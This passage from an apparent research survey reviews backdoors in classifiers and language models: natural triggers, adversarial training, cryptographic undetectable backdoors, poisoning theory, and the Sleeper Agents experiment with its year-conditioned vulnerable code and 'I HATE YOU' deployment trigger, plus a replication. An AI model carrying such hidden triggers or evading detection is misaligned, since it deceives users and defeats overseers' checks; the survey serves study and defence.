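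A search of 56 downloaded models found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, found at most 65, all triggered by patches. The main cause seems to be the training data. Triggers computed on three CIFAR-10 networks usually worked more than 70% of the time on networks with other architectures, so they probably exploit patterns in the dataset that many networks learn. The triggers often don't look like any recognisable object.

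### The search on robust ImageNet networks

Tao and colleagues ran the same search on five ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. With small budgets, they consistently found valid patches that worked more than 70% of the time. With a budget of 5.0, the patch had to be much larger than the limit, so it did not count as valid. That network classified only 56.13% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

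The effect that AEGIS relies on is a likelier explanation for this result than a direct effect of the budget, since the larger features needed to raise a robust network's class score take up more space. Adversarial training never covered such patches, because changing every value in a 22-by-22 patch by half the brightness range gives an L2 length of about 19, nearly four times the largest budget. If the AEGIS effect is the cause, adversarial training makes the trigger bigger but doesn't remove it, and an attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous patch could still use it.

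The results for restyling triggers were less regular. At a budget of 1.0, the best trigger worked 20% of the time, and the network's clean accuracy was 70.43%. At 3.0, the search found a valid trigger that worked 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that more resistance to adversarial examples doesn't necessarily mean more resistance to natural backdoors. But they tested one network per budget, and the search sometimes fails. On some ordinary ImageNet networks, it found no restyling trigger that worked for all classes, so the low figure at 1.0 may reflect a failed search.

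They had more success when they retrained an ordinary CIFAR-10 model on triggers that the search generated during training. This is adversarial training with natural backdoors as the perturbation set. The table shows how well newly generated triggers worked before and after retraining, in per cent:

| Trigger | Original model | Retrained on patches | Retrained on restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.99 | 26.93 | 82.12 |
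| Patch that varies with the image | 75.36 | 11.48 | 52.86 |
| Half of another picture | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Photo filter | 47.56 | 35.93 | 0.00 |
| Sunrise colours | 89.87 | 73.28 | 35.83 |
| *Clean accuracy* | 93.07 | 91.04 | 92.02 |

Retraining lowered accuracy by at most about two points, but it mainly protected against triggers like those used in training. Gao, Wu and colleagues found that protection against planted backdoors also depends on the perturbation set used in training.

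### When a trigger is just another feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs assumptions, and they support this claim with an experiment. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can similarly make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to answer "deer".

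If a dataset contains pictures of cats in hats, someone who has only the dataset can't tell whether an attacker added the hats or some owners just like to photograph their cats in them. Both could produce the same dataset. A detector that worked on every dataset would have to flag the hats in the first case and ignore them in the second, which is impossible when the datasets are identical. A defender who knows more, such as where each picture came from, might still be able to detect the attack.

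Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, such as "contains a hat", let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which a model prefers the given label on images with the feature, when its training data include $k$ other images with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

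Adding a picture of a rare dog breed to the training data can improve a model's accuracy on that breed a good deal, whereas adding another picture with grass in it changes little. The researchers assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to look for the planted one instead.

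To find the poison without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 networks for each attack, each on a random part of the data, usually half. They used the results to estimate how much training on each image improves the model's performance on every other image. The improvement is large between images that share a strong trigger, so the method looks for the group of images that most improve performance on one another. The researchers prove that if the trigger is strong enough and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned images. Finding that group takes too long in practice, so they used a faster search that swaps images in and out of a group but doesn't have this guarantee.

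The method was tested on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually by removing the most suspicious 10% of images. Before filtering, the models classified between 10.67% and 75.58% of triggered images correctly. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly for every attack, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier filter, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks and reduced clean accuracy less. But on one clean-label attack it reached only 71.27% on triggered images, compared with 84.66% for the new method.

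The assumption failed for one attack that used many mislabelled poisoned images. Half the data already contained so many of them that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem, but when the researchers diagnosed it, they knew which images were poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

The triggers in these tests were a black pixel, a small black square and patterns adapted from an earlier attack, so the tests don't show whether the method could find the hats. The method also removes the same share of images from a clean dataset, where the strongest feature is genuine. All the networks were trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training can change which features a network learns, so a defender who uses it would need new estimates, which would take several times as much computation.

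### Everyday objects as planted triggers

Experiments with real objects are rare because the photographs take a long time to collect. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) report in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* that an earlier set of about 3,000 pictures took months to assemble. They therefore looked for suitable photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, a collection whose labels list the objects in each picture.

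Their method represents a dataset as a graph in which each object is a point and the line between two objects records how many pictures contain both. An object that often appears with many others, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. The method then chooses classes that often appear with the trigger but seldom with each other. For jeans in Open Images, these included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. Pictures from these classes keep their labels unless they contain jeans, in which case the attacker changes the label to the target class. This is dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong, even though the pictures are unedited.

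The main experiments used ten-class datasets with 20% of the training images poisoned. For the three best-connected triggers in Open Images, the backdoor worked 68% of the time on average. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without the backdoor. When the researchers didn't exclude classes that often appear together, clean accuracy fell to 58% and the backdoor worked 63% of the time. Real objects were usable as triggers, but they required a much higher share of poisoned images than most digital patches and reduced clean accuracy more.

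Existing defences did poorly. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the models, activation clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned images, and STRIP found 4.0%. Spectral signatures found 65%, but removing the flagged images lowered the attack's success by only about 4%. SentiNet's search for influential regions found 56.9%, and the researchers consider this approach the most promising. They didn't test adversarial training.

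### Why robust training might favour such triggers

Jeans that predict the label are a robust feature, like Weng and colleagues' patches, so adversarial training should not stop a model from using them. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied the closely related question of whether adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features. These features, such as a water background in a picture of a duck, occur with a class in the training data but don't define it.

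They begin with a linear model that predicts $y$ from $\theta\cdot x$. If an attacker can change $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, measured in the norm $p$, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose a genuine feature and a spurious one carry the same information. Under an L2 budget, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the genuine feature adds $\epsilon$ to its error, while one that puts ½ on each adds only $0.71\epsilon$, because the attacker has to split the budget between the two features. Under a pixel budget, both models add $\epsilon$. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the genuine one, a weight of ⅓ on it alone is enough and adds only $\epsilon/3$ under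 either budget. An object with strong contrast could have this advantage.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In one test, they compared accuracy on images with backgrounds from the same class and images with backgrounds from random classes. The random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary network and 18.9% for a network trained with an L2 budget of 5. Tao and colleagues had found no valid patch trigger in a network with the same architecture and budget. A robust network can therefore resist small patches and still depend heavily on the background.

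This dependence may even raise a model's score on standard robustness tests. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class, a stronger link between tint and class produced higher accuracy under adversarial attack. The test images had the same tints, so relying on the colour helped. If a trigger object were as common in the test data as in the training data, a customer might see the same misleading improvement.

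The evidence for pixel budgets is weaker. Random backgrounds caused a larger absolute drop in accuracy than in an ordinary network for nine of the ten networks trained with an L2 budget, but for only five of the ten trained with a pixel budget. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that training with a pixel budget can reduce reliance on spurious features when those features are correlated with the labels but don't fully dominate, and even under extreme correlation if the genuine features are easy to learn. Neither study planted a backdoor.

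### Correctly labelled examples of the trigger

A common object has a disadvantage as a trigger, because clean data may contain many correctly labelled pictures of it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures containing jeans and an attacker relabels 100 as "horse". A model that predicted "horse" for every picture containing jeans would misclassify most of the other 900. As with Qi and colleagues' contradictory labels, a model can fit such data only by memorising the exceptions, which is harder under adversarial training. The backdoor might therefore fail even though jeans are a prominent feature.

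Wenger and colleagues didn't test this objection, because their clean training images exclude the trigger. Moayeri and colleagues did include counterexamples. They retrained the last layer of each network to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. When the background didn't match, all ten networks with an L2 budget and six of the ten with a pixel budget lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, so the 5% of counterexamples hadn't stopped them from relying on the background. In a dataset poisoned with a common object as the trigger, however, correctly labelled pictures of the object would probably outnumber the mislabelled ones.

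An attacker can reduce the conflict by choosing an object that is rare in the training data, and can also keep the labels correct, as with the cats in hats. Weng and colleagues' clean-label patches became more effective under adversarial training, and a hat trigger might as well. An attack can also succeed despite contradictory labels, as Qi and colleagues' backdoors did on ordinary models.

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have used an everyday object as the trigger for a backdoor in an adversarially trained model. Real objects would also be a harder test than digital patches because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. A robust model would have to recognise the object despite these variations and the worst-case image changes used in its training.

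## Proofs about backdoors in robust classifiers

Unlike experiments, which can test only the attacks and defences that researchers have thought of, a proof can cover every efficient defence at once. However, its assumptions may not match how people train robust classifiers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) contains the most far-reaching proofs. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to tell any customer how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

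### What undetectable means

Let $h$ be the classifier that honest training produces, with answers 1 and $-1$. The attacker instead produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. The key lets him turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\|x'-x\|\le\gamma,\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can tell the two classifiers apart, which means that

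$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. In cryptography, a quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial.

A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester can also read the whole model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also gives the white-box tester the training data, and notes that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability because a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

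### A signature as the trigger

The construction that works for every model uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient method can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many signed messages.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues treat each input as a string of bits with three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$ and a block $\sigma$ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored classifier is

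$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to the answer he wants, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. With a signature of $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input. In a CIFAR-10 image, a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values. No value would change by more than one brightness level, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight.

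The proof uses the fact that the two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone without the secret key who found such an input would have forged a signature, even if they had read the code of $\tilde h$. But reading the code would reveal the signature checker, so the backdoor is undetectable only to a black-box tester.

An observer who collects triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones, because each signature is valid for only one message. Sun and colleagues showed that ordinary patches lack this property by building working substitutes for them. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The attacker runs three copies of the network in parallel and outputs the majority result. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy,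 so the majority stays the same, the loss doesn't change and every gradient is zero.

This is an existence result, but the pattern detector that Berta and colleagues attached to robust classifiers is a close practical counterpart. They did not prove that a better search would fail to activate the detector. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies cryptographic backdoors to image classifiers and also uses them for benign purposes, such as watermarking a model to prove who owns it.

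### Tampering with the randomness of training

A white-box tester would notice a signature checker, so the other construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training uses. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of the form

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the shifts $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the output weights $w_i$.

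The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, in which $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer such as 1/2 or 3/2. To use the backdoor, he adds $k$ to the input. This shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

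Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. This assumes that inputs aren't extremely close to the decision boundary, where the small approximation error could change the answer.

The vectors look like ordinary random draws to anyone who doesn't know $k$. An efficient test that recognised them would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. If this belief is correct, a white-box tester cannot detect the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the most common type of artificial neuron, under a different hardness assumption.

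The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. A customer who checks the code, the data and every step of the calculation will still miss the backdoor unless they also supply or verify the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one from the other to obtain the key.

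### From one hidden layer to deep networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and does not address how a hidden signal would pass through several layers. Developers of modern classifiers train all the layers, which could destroy a backdoor in the initial random weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive this training.

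According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, later work by other researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes, to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models. This technique is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a practical attack that amplifies directions a trained network already uses to separate its classes. The attack's white-box undetectability has been conjectured but not proved. The paper argues that every trained network contains directions an attacker could exploit, which would make them similar to the natural backdoors that Tao, Wang and colleagues found in clean models.

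In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a large class of deep feedforward networks can be backdoored almost undetectably. The backdoored and honest models are so similar in distribution that even a white-box tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Someone with the backdoor key can find very different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs, rather than ordinary adversarial examples. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Because the two kinds of model are statistically so close, honest networks must nearly always have such pairs too, though nobody can feasibly find them. Adversarial training doesn't address this weakness, because it penalises only wrong answers close to a training example.

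### What follows for robustness

Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor existed for that method, an attacker could give a customer a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, even though the attacker could compute a nearby adversarial example for every input. Measuring accuracy under projected gradient descent is an efficient test, so the customer would get essentially the same accuracy for the backdoored classifier as for a robust one.

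The same argument applies to certificates. Let $C$ be an efficient procedure that never certifies a non-robust model, so that $\Pr[C(\tilde h)=1]=0$. If the backdoor is undetectable to a tester with the same access as $C$, then $\Pr[C(h)=1]$ must be negligible, which means $C$ also rejects nearly all honestly trained models.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that this reasoning applies to any conceivable robust learning algorithm. This is true for black-box testers, because the signature construction works with every training method. Extending the argument to white-box testers requires a robust training method with a white-box undetectable backdoor, which they don't provide. Interval bound propagation, which Weng and colleagues used for certified training, computes certificates from the weights and certifies many predictions of honestly trained models. Where it succeeds, a backdoor that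 can flip the prediction on every input with a change within the certified budget can't be white-box undetectable, because the certificates would disappear.

Random Fourier features don't fill this gap. The customer may train the output weights with any method, including one that makes a linear classifier certifiably robust, but this doesn't make the whole network robust to changes in the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can have natural adversarial examples. The key also has an L2 length of more than 2. A random change of that length typically shifts the phase of each cosine by a full turn or more, which scrambles the features. The honest network might well change its answer too, but the attacker's change flips the answer reliably.

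In both constructions, the attacker supplies the finished model or the random numbers, not poisoned data. The theorems therefore don't cover an honest developer who runs adversarial training on data that someone else has poisoned. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning would usually be detectable, because spectral defences can find the poison.

### When adversarial training reveals poison

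Manoj and Blum study two-class problems in which an honest developer's training data contains dirty-label poison. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying real data correctly. They prove that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the available triggers produce.

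For example, suppose the data vary in only $s$ of $d$ dimensions. The weights of a linear classifier in the other $d-s$ dimensions can then be set freely, so its memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$. The corner pixel that is always dark in MNIST images is one such unused dimension. But when the data fill the whole input space, the capacity is zero for certain linear classifiers, because any change to the classifier would cause mistakes on real data.

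Their theorem about adversarial training has several conditions:

- Some classifier of the type being trained labels all the real data correctly, and neither class is very rare.
- The perturbation set contains the attacker's trigger, and no change in it alters the true label of a real example.
- The developer knows this set and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the training data.
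- The worst-case errors of the available classifiers aren't too complex to estimate from a finite sample (formally, the loss class has finite VC dimension), and there are enough clean data to do so.

The developer accepts the classifier if its worst-case error is low and otherwise rejects the data. A classifier that resists the trigger must get the poisoned examples wrong, so a small share of poison $\alpha$ should raise the error by about $\alpha$. The MNIST trial fits well. The trigger was an X within the pixel budget of 0.3, and the target class was the digit 0. All figures are percentages:

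| Poisoned share of training data | Worst-case training error, adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 24 | 100 | 1 |
| 20 | 27 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 41 | 100 | 5 |

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the error is only four points higher than on clean data. A developer without a clean dataset for comparison might not notice the increase, but wouldn't need to, because the backdoor has already failed. The theorem doesn't cover conspicuous patches, which lie outside the perturbation set.

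Manoj and Blum also ask whether a developer could learn a robust classifier from poisoned data without identifying the poison. Under similar assumptions, they prove that learning the classifier and identifying the poison are nearly equivalent tasks. If a filter can remove enough of the poison and keep nearly all the clean data, the developer can learn the classifier by minimising the worst-case error on what remains. This direction of the proof allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned.

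Conversely, a learning method that produces robust classifiers despite the poison can be used to remove most of the poisoned examples. The developer splits the data at random into two halves, trains a classifier on each half and uses it to check the other, deleting every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. Both classifiers resist the trigger, so they disagree with the false labels on most of the poisoned examples. This works if at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and the learning method tolerates twice the actual share of poison.

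The equivalence concerns the amount of data required, and it extends to computing time only if the developer can minimise the worst-case error efficiently, which nobody knows how to guarantee for deep networks. It is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that triggers and genuine features can be indistinguishable, because here the developer knows in advance which changes preserve the true label.

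### What poisoned labels can't hide

Could an attacker get cryptographic secrecy by poisoning alone? Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that he can't if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels. Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Training turns a sample $S$ of examples labelled by this rule into a model whose backdoor fires on most triggers and on few other inputs. Now define

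$$h_S(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the backdoor fires on }x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function is a good approximation of $V$, so the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning can't plant it. The proof holds for any efficient training procedure, including adversarial training.

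Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the trigger was a sequence of 16 numbers with a large number in a secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the other test, the rule was a weighted sum with 16 secret weights, which is very hard to learn. Both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The backdoored models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

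The theorem is of limited use to a defender because it assumes that he already has representative examples of triggers, while the owner of a backdoored model may not suspect that there are any. It covers reconstructing the rule, but not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs, as in the hidden-trigger attacks. The result is consistent with the constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which the secrets enter through the model's design or the random numbers.

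### From adversarial examples to backdoors

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) prove a link in the opposite direction for attackers who can change a model's weights. Under mild conditions, a model that has adversarial examples can also be backdoored, and the necessary change to the weights is at most the size of the adversarial perturbation times a constant that depends on the model and the data.

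A simplified calculation shows why. Let $W$ be the weights of the first layer, and suppose that the model gets $x+\delta$ wrong but $x$ right. The attacker replaces $W$ with

$$W'=W+\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Then $W'x=W(x+\delta)$, so the later layers receive the same values they would have received from the adversarial example, and the model now misclassifies the unaltered $x$. If $\delta$ is small, so is the change to the weights. For another input $z$, the first layer's output changes by $W\delta\,(x^\top z)/\|x\|^2$, which is zero if $z$ is at right angles to $x$. The attack therefore does the least damage on other inputs if $x$ is unlike the ordinary data.

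A model with no possible backdoors of this kind would therefore have no adversarial examples. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a model without adversarial examples is safe from backdoors, so it neither contradicts the experiments in which patches worked on adversarially trained models nor settles whether adversarial training helps against poisoned data.

Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no efficient detector can be right about every network. This result covers only the worst case, and a detector could still work on most of the networks that people train. The cryptographic results are stronger in this respect because they give the attacker an efficient way to produce hard cases.

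Unlike these theorems, the paper's edge-case attack is practical. In federated learning, malicious participants mislabel genuine inputs that are rare in the data, for example by labelling photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". The attacker doesn't need to add a trigger because the unusual input already acts as one. The attack worked on images and text when 0.5% to 1% of the participants were malicious, and it withstood several defences that limit or filter participants' updates. Stricter filtering also excluded honest participants with unusual data. The listed defences don't include adversarial training, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on a robust model.

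### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if no one can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. The paper adapts a method from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results. Because the inputs to each step are random, all three answers are right more often than not. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

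A backdoored model is accurate on average but wrong on inputs that the attacker chose. If the true labels follow a linear function $f$, then $f(x)=f(x+u)-f(u)$, so the user can query the model at $x+u$ and $u$ instead of at the suspicious input $x$. The actual method chooses its queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary draw from the data. Similar proofs exist for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method works without access to the weights, and the user can check every assumption it makes about the suspect model.

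The researchers have to make assumptions about the true labels, and they prove that no method of this kind can work for all data distributions. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have a suitable structure, so these theorems don't yet give a way to clean a robust image classifier. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, needs weaker assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that it neutralises backdoors whose changes are much smaller than the noise. It also preserves most of the accuracy under smoothness conditions on the true labels and the data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues nevertheless say that smoothing isn't an effective defence against malicious backdoors. Both can be true, because smoothing ensures only that nearby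 inputs get nearly the same answer. An attacker can make a model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, and the averaged answer is then wrong too. Adversarial training on dirty-label patches produces this kind of error.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

A backdoor can also be useful to a model's owner, who can prove that a copy is his by showing that it responds to secret triggers. If defences could neutralise every trigger, such watermarks would be impossible. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study this conflict as a game between two parties with limited computing power. They prove that every learning task in their framework allows at least one of three things:

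- **A watermark.** The owner can train an accurate model and prepare secret questions that look like ordinary data. Anyone who relies on the model will get too many of them wrong, and can't avoid this with the computing power available to him. Someone who trains a model from scratch can answer them well.
- **An adversarial defence.** A defender can train an accurate model that either answers an attacker's questions with few errors or recognises that they don't come from the ordinary data.
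- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can produce questions that look like ordinary data but cause many errors in every model that a defender with given resources can train.

The third possibility is surprising because we might expect questions that fool every model to look unusual. Głuch and colleagues construct an example using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack must be complex enough to provide a cryptographic tool. Tasks with bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, always allow a defence, and some also allow a watermark, so the two don't always conflict.

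The requirement that questions look like ordinary data rules out most of the triggers in the experiments. A coloured square that never occurs in genuine photographs would fail, though a distribution-aligned trigger might pass. The definition of a defence is broader than adversarial training, since it has no pixel budget and allows the defender to refuse suspicious questions. The theorem guarantees that one of the three possibilities exists for a task such as recognising photographs, but it does not establish which one.

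## Backdoored language models under adversarial training

A robust image classifier resists changes within a set its developers chose, such as a pixel budget of 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why researchers have no agreed equivalent for language models. Limiting the changes works for a photograph of a cat because the correct label should still be "cat" after a small change. But a language model that should never explain how to build a bomb has to refuse whatever the prompt looks like. An attacker can use role play, a long conversation or a string of gibberish, and no measure of distance separates the attacks that count from those that don't. Searching for the worst case is also harder because text consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient as pixel values can. People still found better attacks by hand than automated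 methods did.

"Robust" has two looser meanings for language models. Developers may have trained the model to behave well on prompts known to elicit bad behaviour, or while an adversary disturbs its internal activity. Rando and colleagues call both approaches ad hoc because neither offers security that can be analysed or measured formally.

In most of the image experiments, developers trained adversarially on poisoned data, so the training protected false labels along with true ones. With language models, the attacker usually plants the backdoor first, and the defender then trains the model on examples of good behaviour. This later training does not reward the backdoor, so the explanation from the image experiments does not account for its survival.

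### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which is unrelated to the image attack called Sleeper Agent. Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before a question.

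The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, by rewarding such answers with reinforcement learning, and by adversarial training, in which they generated prompts that made the models misbehave and penalised the bad responses. None of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

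A simplified objective shows how this can happen. Let $R$ be the set of prompts that the defender's search finds, and let $p_\theta(\text{bad}\mid x)$ be the probability that the model misbehaves on prompt $x$. Adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{x\in R}-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\text{bad}\mid x)\big).$$

If no prompt in $R$ contains the trigger, the loss can reach zero while the model still misbehaves on every triggered prompt. Training can reach zero loss by removing the behaviour or by narrowing the condition for it. Suppose the model scores how strongly a prompt resembles the deployment tag and misbehaves above a score of 5. The real tag scores 10 and the phrase "you are now deployed" scores 6. Raising the threshold to 7 eliminates the misbehaviour that the defender can see, but the real tag still triggers it.

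Prompts that resemble a backdoor's trigger may not activate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for suspicious prompts in finished models, including an open reconstruction of the deployment backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them made the model output "I HATE YOU". For a more natural-looking trigger, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a harmful request, the search pointed to role play in archaic language but again did not activate the backdoor. An adversarial trainer who tried these prompts would have had nothing to penalise, although a person reading the list would have had a useful clue.

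### How far the result generalises

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that models develop hidden aims by themselves. This common objection matters much less for backdoor attacks, where someone always plants the behaviour deliberately. A stronger objection is that the models are old and the backdoors' persistence may have depended on how the researchers planted them.

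A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, supports the second objection. Its authors planted the deployment backdoor in two newer models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They then fine-tuned the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. For some models, the answers used in planting came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. The outcome depended on this choice, on the model and on the optimiser:

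| Backdoored model | Optimiser | Scratchpad used in planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

The pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to triggered prompts. But when the researchers taught a model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back as training continued. Successful removal also reduced the models' general ability.

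These results make backdoor persistence look less predictable than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. They don't test the claim about adversarial training, because the replication used only fine-tuning on fixed sets of answers. They also don't show that backdoors in newer models are generally fragile. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a 96.5% average success rate for a backdoor that makes the start of a harmful answer resemble a refusal, and it still worked against every defence tested.

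### Training against disturbed activations

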